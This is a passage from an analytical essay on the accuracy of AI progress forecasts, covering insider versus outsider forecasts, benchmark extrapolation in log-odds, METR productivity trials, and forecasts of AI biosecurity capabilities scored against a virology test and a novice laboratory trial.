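Developers' lead over outsiders could grow if companies don't release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, seven of them at frontier companies, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such models, ten expected companies to keep them to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments.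 The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a released model would also help competitors, while those who expected release most often cited companies' need for revenue and investment.

Insiders also know what their company plans to train. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it had to guess whether anyone had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5. Staff who worked on large training runs could have answered for their own company but not necessarily for its rivals, and most benchmark questions are about the best score by any company's model.

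Developers can predict part of a model's performance before training it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's loss and some of its coding results. These predictions are much less reliable for abilities that smaller models lack altogether.

These advantages should make insiders better at forecasting how their own company's next model will do on existing tests, but not necessarily better calibrated. A forecaster who knows only that 30% of similar events happen, and says 30% every time, is perfectly calibrated. An insider might be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is far more useful, but would still be badly calibrated if they gave 99% to events that happen 80% of the time.

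### The case against insiders

Developers have commercial reasons to predict fast progress. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and so have to manage investors' expectations. The founder was explaining why companies would release their models, but the same pressure affects what their leaders publicly predict. It should have less effect on researchers who answer anonymously, so leaders' public predictions are a poor substitute for forecasts by their staff.

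Developers may also believe too strongly in their own methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. This problem is probably worse inside a company, because people who doubt its approach have less reason to work there.

Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. That could be because company staff are too optimistic, or because they have seen more. Academics can be biased too, especially if they work on a competing approach. We can't tell from the interviews which group is right, because they did not produce a set of probabilities to score. The sample was also small and unusual. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations.

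Vague wording makes insiders' claims harder to check. Redwood Research notes that some of Anthropic's statements about powerful AI by early 2027 use phrases such as "we expect", which suggests a probability above 50%, while others use "could", which might mean roughly 25%.

People also remember predictions selectively. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026, five had been resolved, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Three of the four misses were well-known remarks by Amodei, Musk and Altman. These five are not a random sample, since cautious predictions seldom become famous. Even in a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Companies can create the opposite bias by reminding people only of the predictions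 that came true.

### What early access to o3 was worth

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the AI Digest survey was open. The announcement gave outsiders a result that some OpenAI staff already knew, so outsiders' forecasts with and without that knowledge can be compared.

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that people who responded after this rise gave much higher forecasts. Their median must have been at least 40%, because the median for the whole survey was 40% and most earlier respondents had forecast less than 24%.

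The two groups were different people, but the organisers recruited them in much the same way, so most of the difference probably comes from the announcement. The organisers also updated the starting scores they showed respondents, which would have had the same effect.

A forecaster's error can be divided into a part about the present and a part about the future:

y − f = (c − k) + (y − c) − (f − k)

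The forecast is f, and the outcome is y. The best score the forecaster knew about is k, and the best score any model had achieved by the time of the forecast, published or not, is c. All four are in log-odds. So c − k measures how out of date the forecaster's information was, y − c is the gain that followed, and f − k is the gain the forecaster expected.

Suppose an outsider forecast 15% just before the announcement, when OpenAI already had o3's result. The outsider's forecast was too low by 1.36, which breaks down as follows:

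| | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Gain the outsider didn't know about (2% to 24%) | +2.74 |
| Gain that followed during 2025 (24% to 40.7%) | +0.78 |
| Gain the outsider expected (2% to 15%) | −2.16 |
| Total error | 1.36 |

This outsider expected nearly three times as much progress as models actually made after o3. The forecast was too low only because models were already much better than the outsider knew.

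An OpenAI employee who knew o3's score early would have avoided that mistake, but would still have had to predict how scores would change over the following year. The answer would have been 24% if scores had stayed the same and 83% if they had risen by as much again in log-odds.

An employee who forecast 40% in early December would have looked far more perceptive than the outsiders who answered that week, but would have done no better than many who answered in January. A test of foresight should compare the employee's forecast with the January ones, because those respondents also knew o3's score. That comparison would measure any advantage the employee still had from knowing OpenAI's plans for its next models.

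The announcement also affected forecasts on RE-Bench. Later respondents generally gave higher forecasts, although the starting score had hardly changed, from 0.60 before o3 to 0.61 afterwards. They seem to have concluded that progress would be faster, as well as that models were already better. Early access to a result can therefore improve a forecast if the result is good evidence about the trend.

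OpenAI had access to all but 50 of FrontierMath's problems and solutions, so its staff could have known more about the test itself than other forecasters did. They wouldn't have this advantage on most questions.

### Differences between groups in LEAP

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic tendency for industry professionals in LEAP to expect faster progress, or for economists to expect slower progress. They compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. They consider the two figures similar, and the small excess is hard to interpret because many of the comparisons involve the same people and related questions.

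These comparisons could easily miss a moderate difference. The second round had answers from 57 industry professionals and 63 computer scientists. With groups of that size, a typical test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about half a standard deviation. Comparing 20 lab employees with the same computer scientists would require a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

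LEAP may also leave out the insiders with the most useful information. Staff at leading labs were less likely than other experts to accept an invitation to join. Those who did may have avoided using confidential results, as the Hypermind participant did after learning GPT-4's score. The forecasts of LEAP's industry members therefore can't show how well someone with full access would do.

Company leaders' forecasts don't seem to represent the views of the whole industry. Murphy and colleagues describe lab leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave 2050 as the year when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, assuming this happened before 2100. Under LEAP's definition, such a system would have to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their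 jobs. The definitions differ, but that probably can't explain a gap of more than 20 years.

The differences between experts and superforecasters are a little clearer. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, while superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. But a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster only about 55% of the time, ignoring ties.

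Some of the largest disagreements are about adoption. In 2024, autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The median expert expected them to provide 20% by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters gave the higher forecast for AI-discovered drugs, expecting them to account for 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%.

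The two groups have since moved closer together. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved because the superforecasters raised their answers more. This suggests they came to think their earlier answers were too low, but nobody can score either set until 2040.

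### Too slow and too fast

Todd found that outsiders predicted slower progress than occurred and company leaders predicted slightly faster progress, but the two groups were often wrong about different things. Outsiders mainly underestimated models' test scores and progress in mathematics. The leaders' best-known overestimates were about deployment, such as how much code AI would write or when agents would change companies' output. If models improve faster than companies adopt them, one person could easily make both mistakes.

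Outsiders can also be too optimistic when they use test results to predict real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with METR time horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark performance. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Work inside a company is much messier than a benchmark, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. But a forecast of AI performance in those companies based on the benchmark trend would have been far too optimistic, and in this case better access to private data would have led forecasters to predict slower progress.

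The direction of a group's errors shows its bias, but a group can be less biased than another without being better calibrated. If a forecaster is calibrated, about half of all events happen before the forecaster's median dates and half after. Suppose nine-tenths of events happen after the leaders' median dates, typically by six months, and nine-tenths happen before the outsiders' median dates, typically by ten years. The leaders would be much more accurate, but the two groups' medians would be equally badly calibrated.

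The leaders' forecasts would still be more useful in this example, especially if their bias were steady. If events always took twice as long as the leaders predicted, anyone could double the predicted time. But that correction would have to work on new predictions, and the leaders' biases are not that regular. For example, OpenAI was too cautious about scientific discoveries, and Amodei about revenue.

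### Former insiders and specialist forecasters

Former lab employees and specialist forecasters fall between the two groups. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, a year before he published *AI 2027* with Lifland and others. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures in 2025, but Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. Its accuracy isn't clear evidence that inside experience helps, because Lifland and other specialists helped write it. Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, gave an Olympiad gold medal almost the same probability as the 2022 tournament's experts did.

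The evidence about specialist forecasters is better. Before the results of the 2025 survey were known, AI Digest named Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford among the notable participants. Cotra finished third and Wildeford 14th out of 421 respondents, according to Epoch AI. If the ranking were random, at least two of the three would finish in the top 14 only about once in 300 surveys.

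That is a fairly strong sign of skill, although other well-known participants may have done worse. It also shows that forecasters can do well without working at a lab. But the survey covered only one year, and Cotra's 2026 forecasts for time horizons proved too low within a few months.

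## Finding why forecasts missed

Some forecasters expected too little because they misread past progress, and others because a new training method arrived after they made their forecasts. Those who expected too much often assumed that a model with high test scores would be just as useful at work.

### Reading progress in percentage points

One of the two mistakes Todd blames for his slow forecasts in early 2025 was treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%. The first rise is closer to one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the equivalent is 10% to 18.5%.

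The error grows with the time span. Suppose a score has risen from 2% to 4% in six months. Three more steps of two percentage points would bring it to 10% after another year and a half, but three more equal steps in log-odds would bring it to 26%. Near the top of the scale, extrapolating in percentage points makes forecasts too high. After a rise from 80% to 90%, the next equal step leads to 100% in percentage points but only 95% in log-odds.

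Someone who makes this mistake tends to forecast too low on tests where scores have just begun to rise and too high on tests that are nearly solved. The AI Digest survey's misses on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern, but respondents expected almost the same gain in log-odds on both, so thinking in percentages probably didn't cause those misses.

Log-odds don't measure ability exactly either. *General capability* argues that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in ability, or the reverse. Even indexes that combine many benchmarks get their units from modelling assumptions, as IQ scores do.

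### Expecting the older trend to return

Todd also gave too much weight to an older, slower trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, although the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

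In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between it and the slower one. That is a reasonable median for someone who thinks both trends are equally likely. But the result was likely to be near one trend or the other, so a distribution with two peaks would have described his uncertainty better than a single number.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to results up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. The index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics all showed strong evidence of faster progress. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, which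 may be why recent training has helped less there.

The choice of starting year makes a very large difference for time horizons. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and extends several of METR's trends to the end of 2026. The new tasks come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon at end of 2026 |
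|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours | 89 days | 124 hours |

Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR published the results for the new tasks. She explains on Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

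The trend since 2024 would have given her a more accurate forecast, but relying on it was risky because it rested on few models. METR also warns that the trend depends on which tasks it includes. A forecaster who always extends the most recent and steepest part of a curve will sometimes extend noise. Forecasters who record which trend they extend, and from what date, can at least check later whether that choice caused the miss.

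Habits from other subjects may also lead forecasters to expect slow change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that people who are good at short-range questions learn to predict little or no change, because that usually works. In its example, a pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0.1%. After 49 years without a pandemic, the second is ahead by 0.94 in total logarithmic score, although the first is perfectly calibrated. A single pandemic then lowers the second forecaster's score by 3.0 more than the first's. Forecasters can therefore build a good record in quiet years through a habit that fails when a field starts to move quickly.

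### New methods

Forecasters predicting MATH scores in the summer of 2021 could not have extrapolated from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the technique became widely known only in early 2022. Google's Minerva used it to score 50.3% in June 2022, which surprised forecasters.

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, are the more recent example. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

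Comparing models with and without a new method is a good way to find out whether it caused a miss. If the models without it stayed on the old trend, the method is a likely cause. But several changes came within a few months of each other. Developers also began using more computing power while models were answering, and Epoch AI can't fully separate the effects. The index's estimated speed-up came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, although the date of the speed-up is uncertain.

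New methods can also make forecasters overreact. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast in the AI Digest survey was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3's announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey also forecast too high. In May 2025 he expected a year-end score clearly above 50%, and he later wrote that even 75% would not have been unreasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The actual score was 40.7%. He concluded that he had read too much into o3's jump and that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

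### Out-of-date scores and expected secrecy

Some forecasters start from an outdated view of what models can do. In late 2024, Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website how the best AI would rank in a programming contest in 2027 (*You should forecast the future of AI*, 2024). Some gave ranges entirely below the middle of the field, although Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 could probably already beat half the participants in some contests. He suspected that people who had last tried a model in early 2023 didn't know how much had changed.

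AI Digest updated its starting score for SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents with lower forecasts had reasoned from the old score. The overall median forecast was still too high, and it would probably have been even higher if those respondents had used the updated score.

The starting score and the final result should also come from the same evaluator. For FrontierMath, AI Digest's respondents started from OpenAI's own figure of 24%, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's testing, in which o3 had scored only 18.7%. The median forecast of 40% implied a gain of 0.75 in log-odds from 24%, while the actual gain in 2025, measured from 18.7%, was 1.09. The forecast was almost exact partly because the starting figure was too high and the expected gain too small, and these errors offset each other.

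Epoch AI thinks a main reason the median forecast for Cybench was too low is that forecasters expected companies to withhold high hacking scores. Asking forecasters to predict both the best published score and the best score any model could achieve would separate their beliefs about secrecy from their beliefs about ability.

### Treating test scores as usefulness

The best-known evidence that people overestimate AI's usefulness comes from a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

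The trial worked as follows:

1. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. They did the work, made any changes that reviewers asked for, and reported how long it took.

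They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. After adjustment for differences in difficulty, the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although everyone had expected them to take less time.

| Forecaster | Expected change in time | Actual time ÷ expected time |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% | 1.57 |
| The programmers, looking back | −20% | 1.49 |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.95 |
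| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.92 |

The machine-learning experts included people from frontier AI companies, so working close to the models did not reliably prevent this mistake. The programmers were good at judging which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about how much AI would help. Using it for months did little to change their minds.

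Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The programmers were too optimistic about the AI they relied on, they already knew their projects very well, those projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. In a separate preliminary test, AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation, tests or the required style. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count many of those solutions as successes.

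The experts may have relied on earlier experiments, which used simpler, artificial tasks and found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster. The trial therefore doesn't prove that benchmark scores misled them. The slowdown may also be specific to expert programmers working on code they know well.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less (15% less to 9% more) for the 47 new participants.

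METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the problem. TFD (2026) re-analysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If programmers can now tell which tasks AI helps with, the tasks they left out would have raised the average speed-up.

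By early 2026, workers were reporting much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data.

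Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

By 2026, the evidence had therefore shifted from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up of unknown size. The machine-learning experts' forecast of 38% was badly wrong for early 2025, but it is just within the range for returning programmers in the second experiment, so their mistake may have been mainly about timing.

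People don't always overestimate usefulness, either. AI Digest's respondents expected rapid progress on benchmarks and still underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Carlini's questionnaire had 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, most of which asked readers for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. A few months later, before he knew any of the answers, Carlini (2025) showed that many of the ranges were too narrow. On the question about programming contests, no possible result falls within more than half of the ranges.

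If four people give ranges of 20–40%, 30–50%, 60–80% and 70–90%, no number is in more than two of them, so at least two people must be wrong. Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout, not just on one question. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion in 2027, but Anthropic was already worth almost $1 trillion by June 2026.

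AI Digest's respondents did better. They could add 80% ranges, and Epoch AI reports what share of them contained the result on each of seven questions. The average was about 77%, and the lowest was 57.7%, for revenue. If errors follow a normal curve, the revenue ranges would need to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain the result 80% of the time. That estimate is rough because it comes from a single result.

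AI Digest gave its respondents recent figures and asked about the next year, while Carlini asked about two dates further away. Fewer than half of AI Digest's respondents gave valid ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

### Does everyone really underestimate AI?

The claim that almost everyone underestimates AI may depend on which forecasts people remember. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd says they were right, but correct forecasts of little change rarely attract attention.

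The best protection against selective memory is to fix the questions in advance and count all of them. The 69 Metaculus questions that Prieto analysed meet this test, and the forecasts showed no overall bias. However, forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, and they differed significantly from forecasts in each of the other three categories (p < 0.01). Prieto found that none of the biggest surprises depended on a result published just before the deadline, unlike the 2022 surprise on MATH.

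In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the same people underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low benchmark forecasts.

Another kind of selection happens before anyone makes a forecast. Researchers tend to design benchmarks that current models fail but later ones might pass, and companies then train models to do well on them. This helps explain why scores rise so fast. It doesn't excuse the forecasters' errors, because they knew they were predicting benchmark scores and could have allowed for it, but it does limit what those errors show about AI in general. The three measures on which progress sped up in Epoch AI's analysis mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers.

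The record also contains fewer independent misses than it appears to, because one new method can raise many scores together. Most of the large underestimates may come from three surprises: the language models of 2022, the reasoning models from late 2024 onward, and the mathematical proofs of 2026. If each surprise had been equally likely to make forecasts too slow or too fast, all three would have made them too slow one time in eight. Even that figure overstates the evidence for a consistent bias, because it is easy to pick out three surprises after the event.

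Not every forecast underestimated progress. Alexander found that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had been about right, AI Digest's respondents were close to the average pace of progress on benchmarks in 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred that year. The evidence supports the narrower claim that forecasters have usually underestimated scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks, especially when predicting more than a year ahead.

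### Which errors forecasters can correct

Forecasters can check the scale, the starting score and the evaluator before they answer. They can also compare their past ranges with results and widen them if necessary. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

These corrections don't prevent every miss. In January 2026 Cotra already used doublings, started from a recent measurement and allowed for faster growth, but her forecast looked too low within weeks. Raising every forecast by a standard amount wouldn't be reliable either, since it would have made the FrontierMath forecasts after o3 worse.

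Nobody can reliably predict when the next important method will arrive or how much it will help. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* suggests that the right explanation may not be among those forecasters are considering. It gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years but did not foresee the rise of large language models. Forecasters can prepare for such surprises only by assigning more probability to unusually fast or slow progress.

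Errors in forecasting AI's usefulness should be easier to correct, since researchers can measure real work. But this is becoming harder because the programmers who benefit most from AI are often the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks.

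## Scoring forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Biologists and biosecurity specialists expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Later that year, forecasters expected language models to more than double the share of beginners who could complete a set of virus-making tasks in a real laboratory, but in a trial the models made no clear difference.

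These two results are the best evidence on how well people forecast dangerous capabilities. Other evidence includes forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings and an estimate of how far one model's hacking ability was ahead of the earlier trend.

### The virology test

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about fixing problems in virology experiments. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and test-takers must identify all the correct ones. Virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while the leading model scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

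These scores are low partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time gets the whole answer right about 22% of the time. Raising accuracy to 85% per statement doubles that to 44%. The model scored twice as high as the virologists, but the difference in their accuracy on individual statements may have been much smaller.

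The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked them when AI would beat the best of five teams of virologists on the test, and most said after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that o3 already matched the top team. AI had probably also reached a second threshold in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

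The forecasts were therefore more than five years too late, although the survey had taken place only months earlier. Some of that error may have come from misjudging what models could already do. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute compared models with the virologists only after seeing how much importance experts attached to the threshold. Respondents therefore probably had no recent score to start from, unlike people who forecast well-known benchmarks.

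### The epidemic estimates

Survey respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was a 0.3% chance in 2028. For each of 13 possible AI capabilities, the experts then estimated the risk again, assuming tests in early 2026 showed that AI had that capability. Assuming AI matched the top virology team, their median estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalists' answers were similar.

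An annual risk of 0.3% means one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, and 1.5% means one about every 67 years. The missed forecast mattered because AI had already reached a level that experts associated with five times the risk, and most of them had thought that level was years away.

But it doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5%. Suppose one person gives both median answers. Their overall estimate has to be an average of the risk with and without the threshold:

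0.3% = P × 1.5% + (1 − P) × r

P is the chance that AI reaches the threshold in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't. P could be at most 20%, even if r were zero. Someone with these views would be surprised if AI reached the threshold by early 2026, and would conclude that AI was improving faster than they had thought. Part of the increase could come from that surprise, and only part from the help such a model would give an attacker. The medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to how the experts were thinking.

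The institute asked a similar question again after o3 had reached the threshold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The institute planned the survey after Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, contacted it in August 2025. The median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion in damage.

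The two surveys had different participants, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's result. Still, if experts had really thought that reaching the threshold multiplied the risk by five, the second median should have been higher. People may be poor at predicting how much a test result will change their minds.

Respondents also disagreed with each other, and the middle half of the estimates in the second survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Events won't settle the disagreement soon, because it would take about 57 years without such an epidemic to double the odds in favour of 0.3% over 1.5%.

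Experts thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

### The laboratory trial

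A model's high test score doesn't show that a beginner can use its advice in a laboratory. Active Site tested whether beginners could do this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest of its kind.

The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It worked as follows:

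1. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models.
2. A random draw gave 76 people access to the internet only, and 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.
3. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no instructions.
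4. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the goal.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

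With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% range is 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from AI.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a model that pooled all the tasks, they were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

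### What forecasters expected from the trial

Parry and colleagues collected their forecasts before the results were known. The table also includes the success rates that the trial's organisers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | With language models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
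| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Trial organisers | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and virologists were furthest off. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between the two.

The forecast of 27% was clearly wrong. If that were the true success rate, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that result would occur in about one in 280. The forecast of 12% for the internet group is harder to fault, because at that rate five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time.

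The evidence that forecasters overestimated AI's effect is stronger when we measure the effect in percentage points than when we measure it as a ratio. A rough 95% range for the difference between the groups is −9 to +6 percentage points, so the 15-point gain implied by the forecasts is very unlikely. But the forecasts also implied that AI would make success 2.3 times as likely, and the trial doesn't quite rule that out. Forecasters overestimated what beginners could do with AI, partly because they overestimated beginners' ability in general.

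The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists mostly misjudged beginners. Hong and colleagues found that the tasks as a whole were much harder for beginners than expert opinion and pilot tests had suggested. The cell task was an exception. Experts had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet.

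The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain. Only 17 virologists took part, and their forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time. The order is therefore fairly likely to be real, but it comes from a single trial. The superforecasters' lower forecasts would also have been less accurate if AI had helped a lot.

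After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

### Why the trial result may already be out of date

The trial's most important limitation is the age of its models. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. One of the trial's senior researchers notes in a METR post (2026) that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial.

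In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step. Only 12 of them completed the DNA task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

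The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could work. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The true rate could be lower, because people with a bad plan might have failed in the laboratory even with a good one. But the models' wrong advice explains at least some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

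Participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have identified a problem from a photograph. But people who used the models more did no better in the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching than by reading.

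In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the stages as separate tasks rather than as one continuous project. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the benefit of AI may depend on how much the user already knows, and METR points out that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

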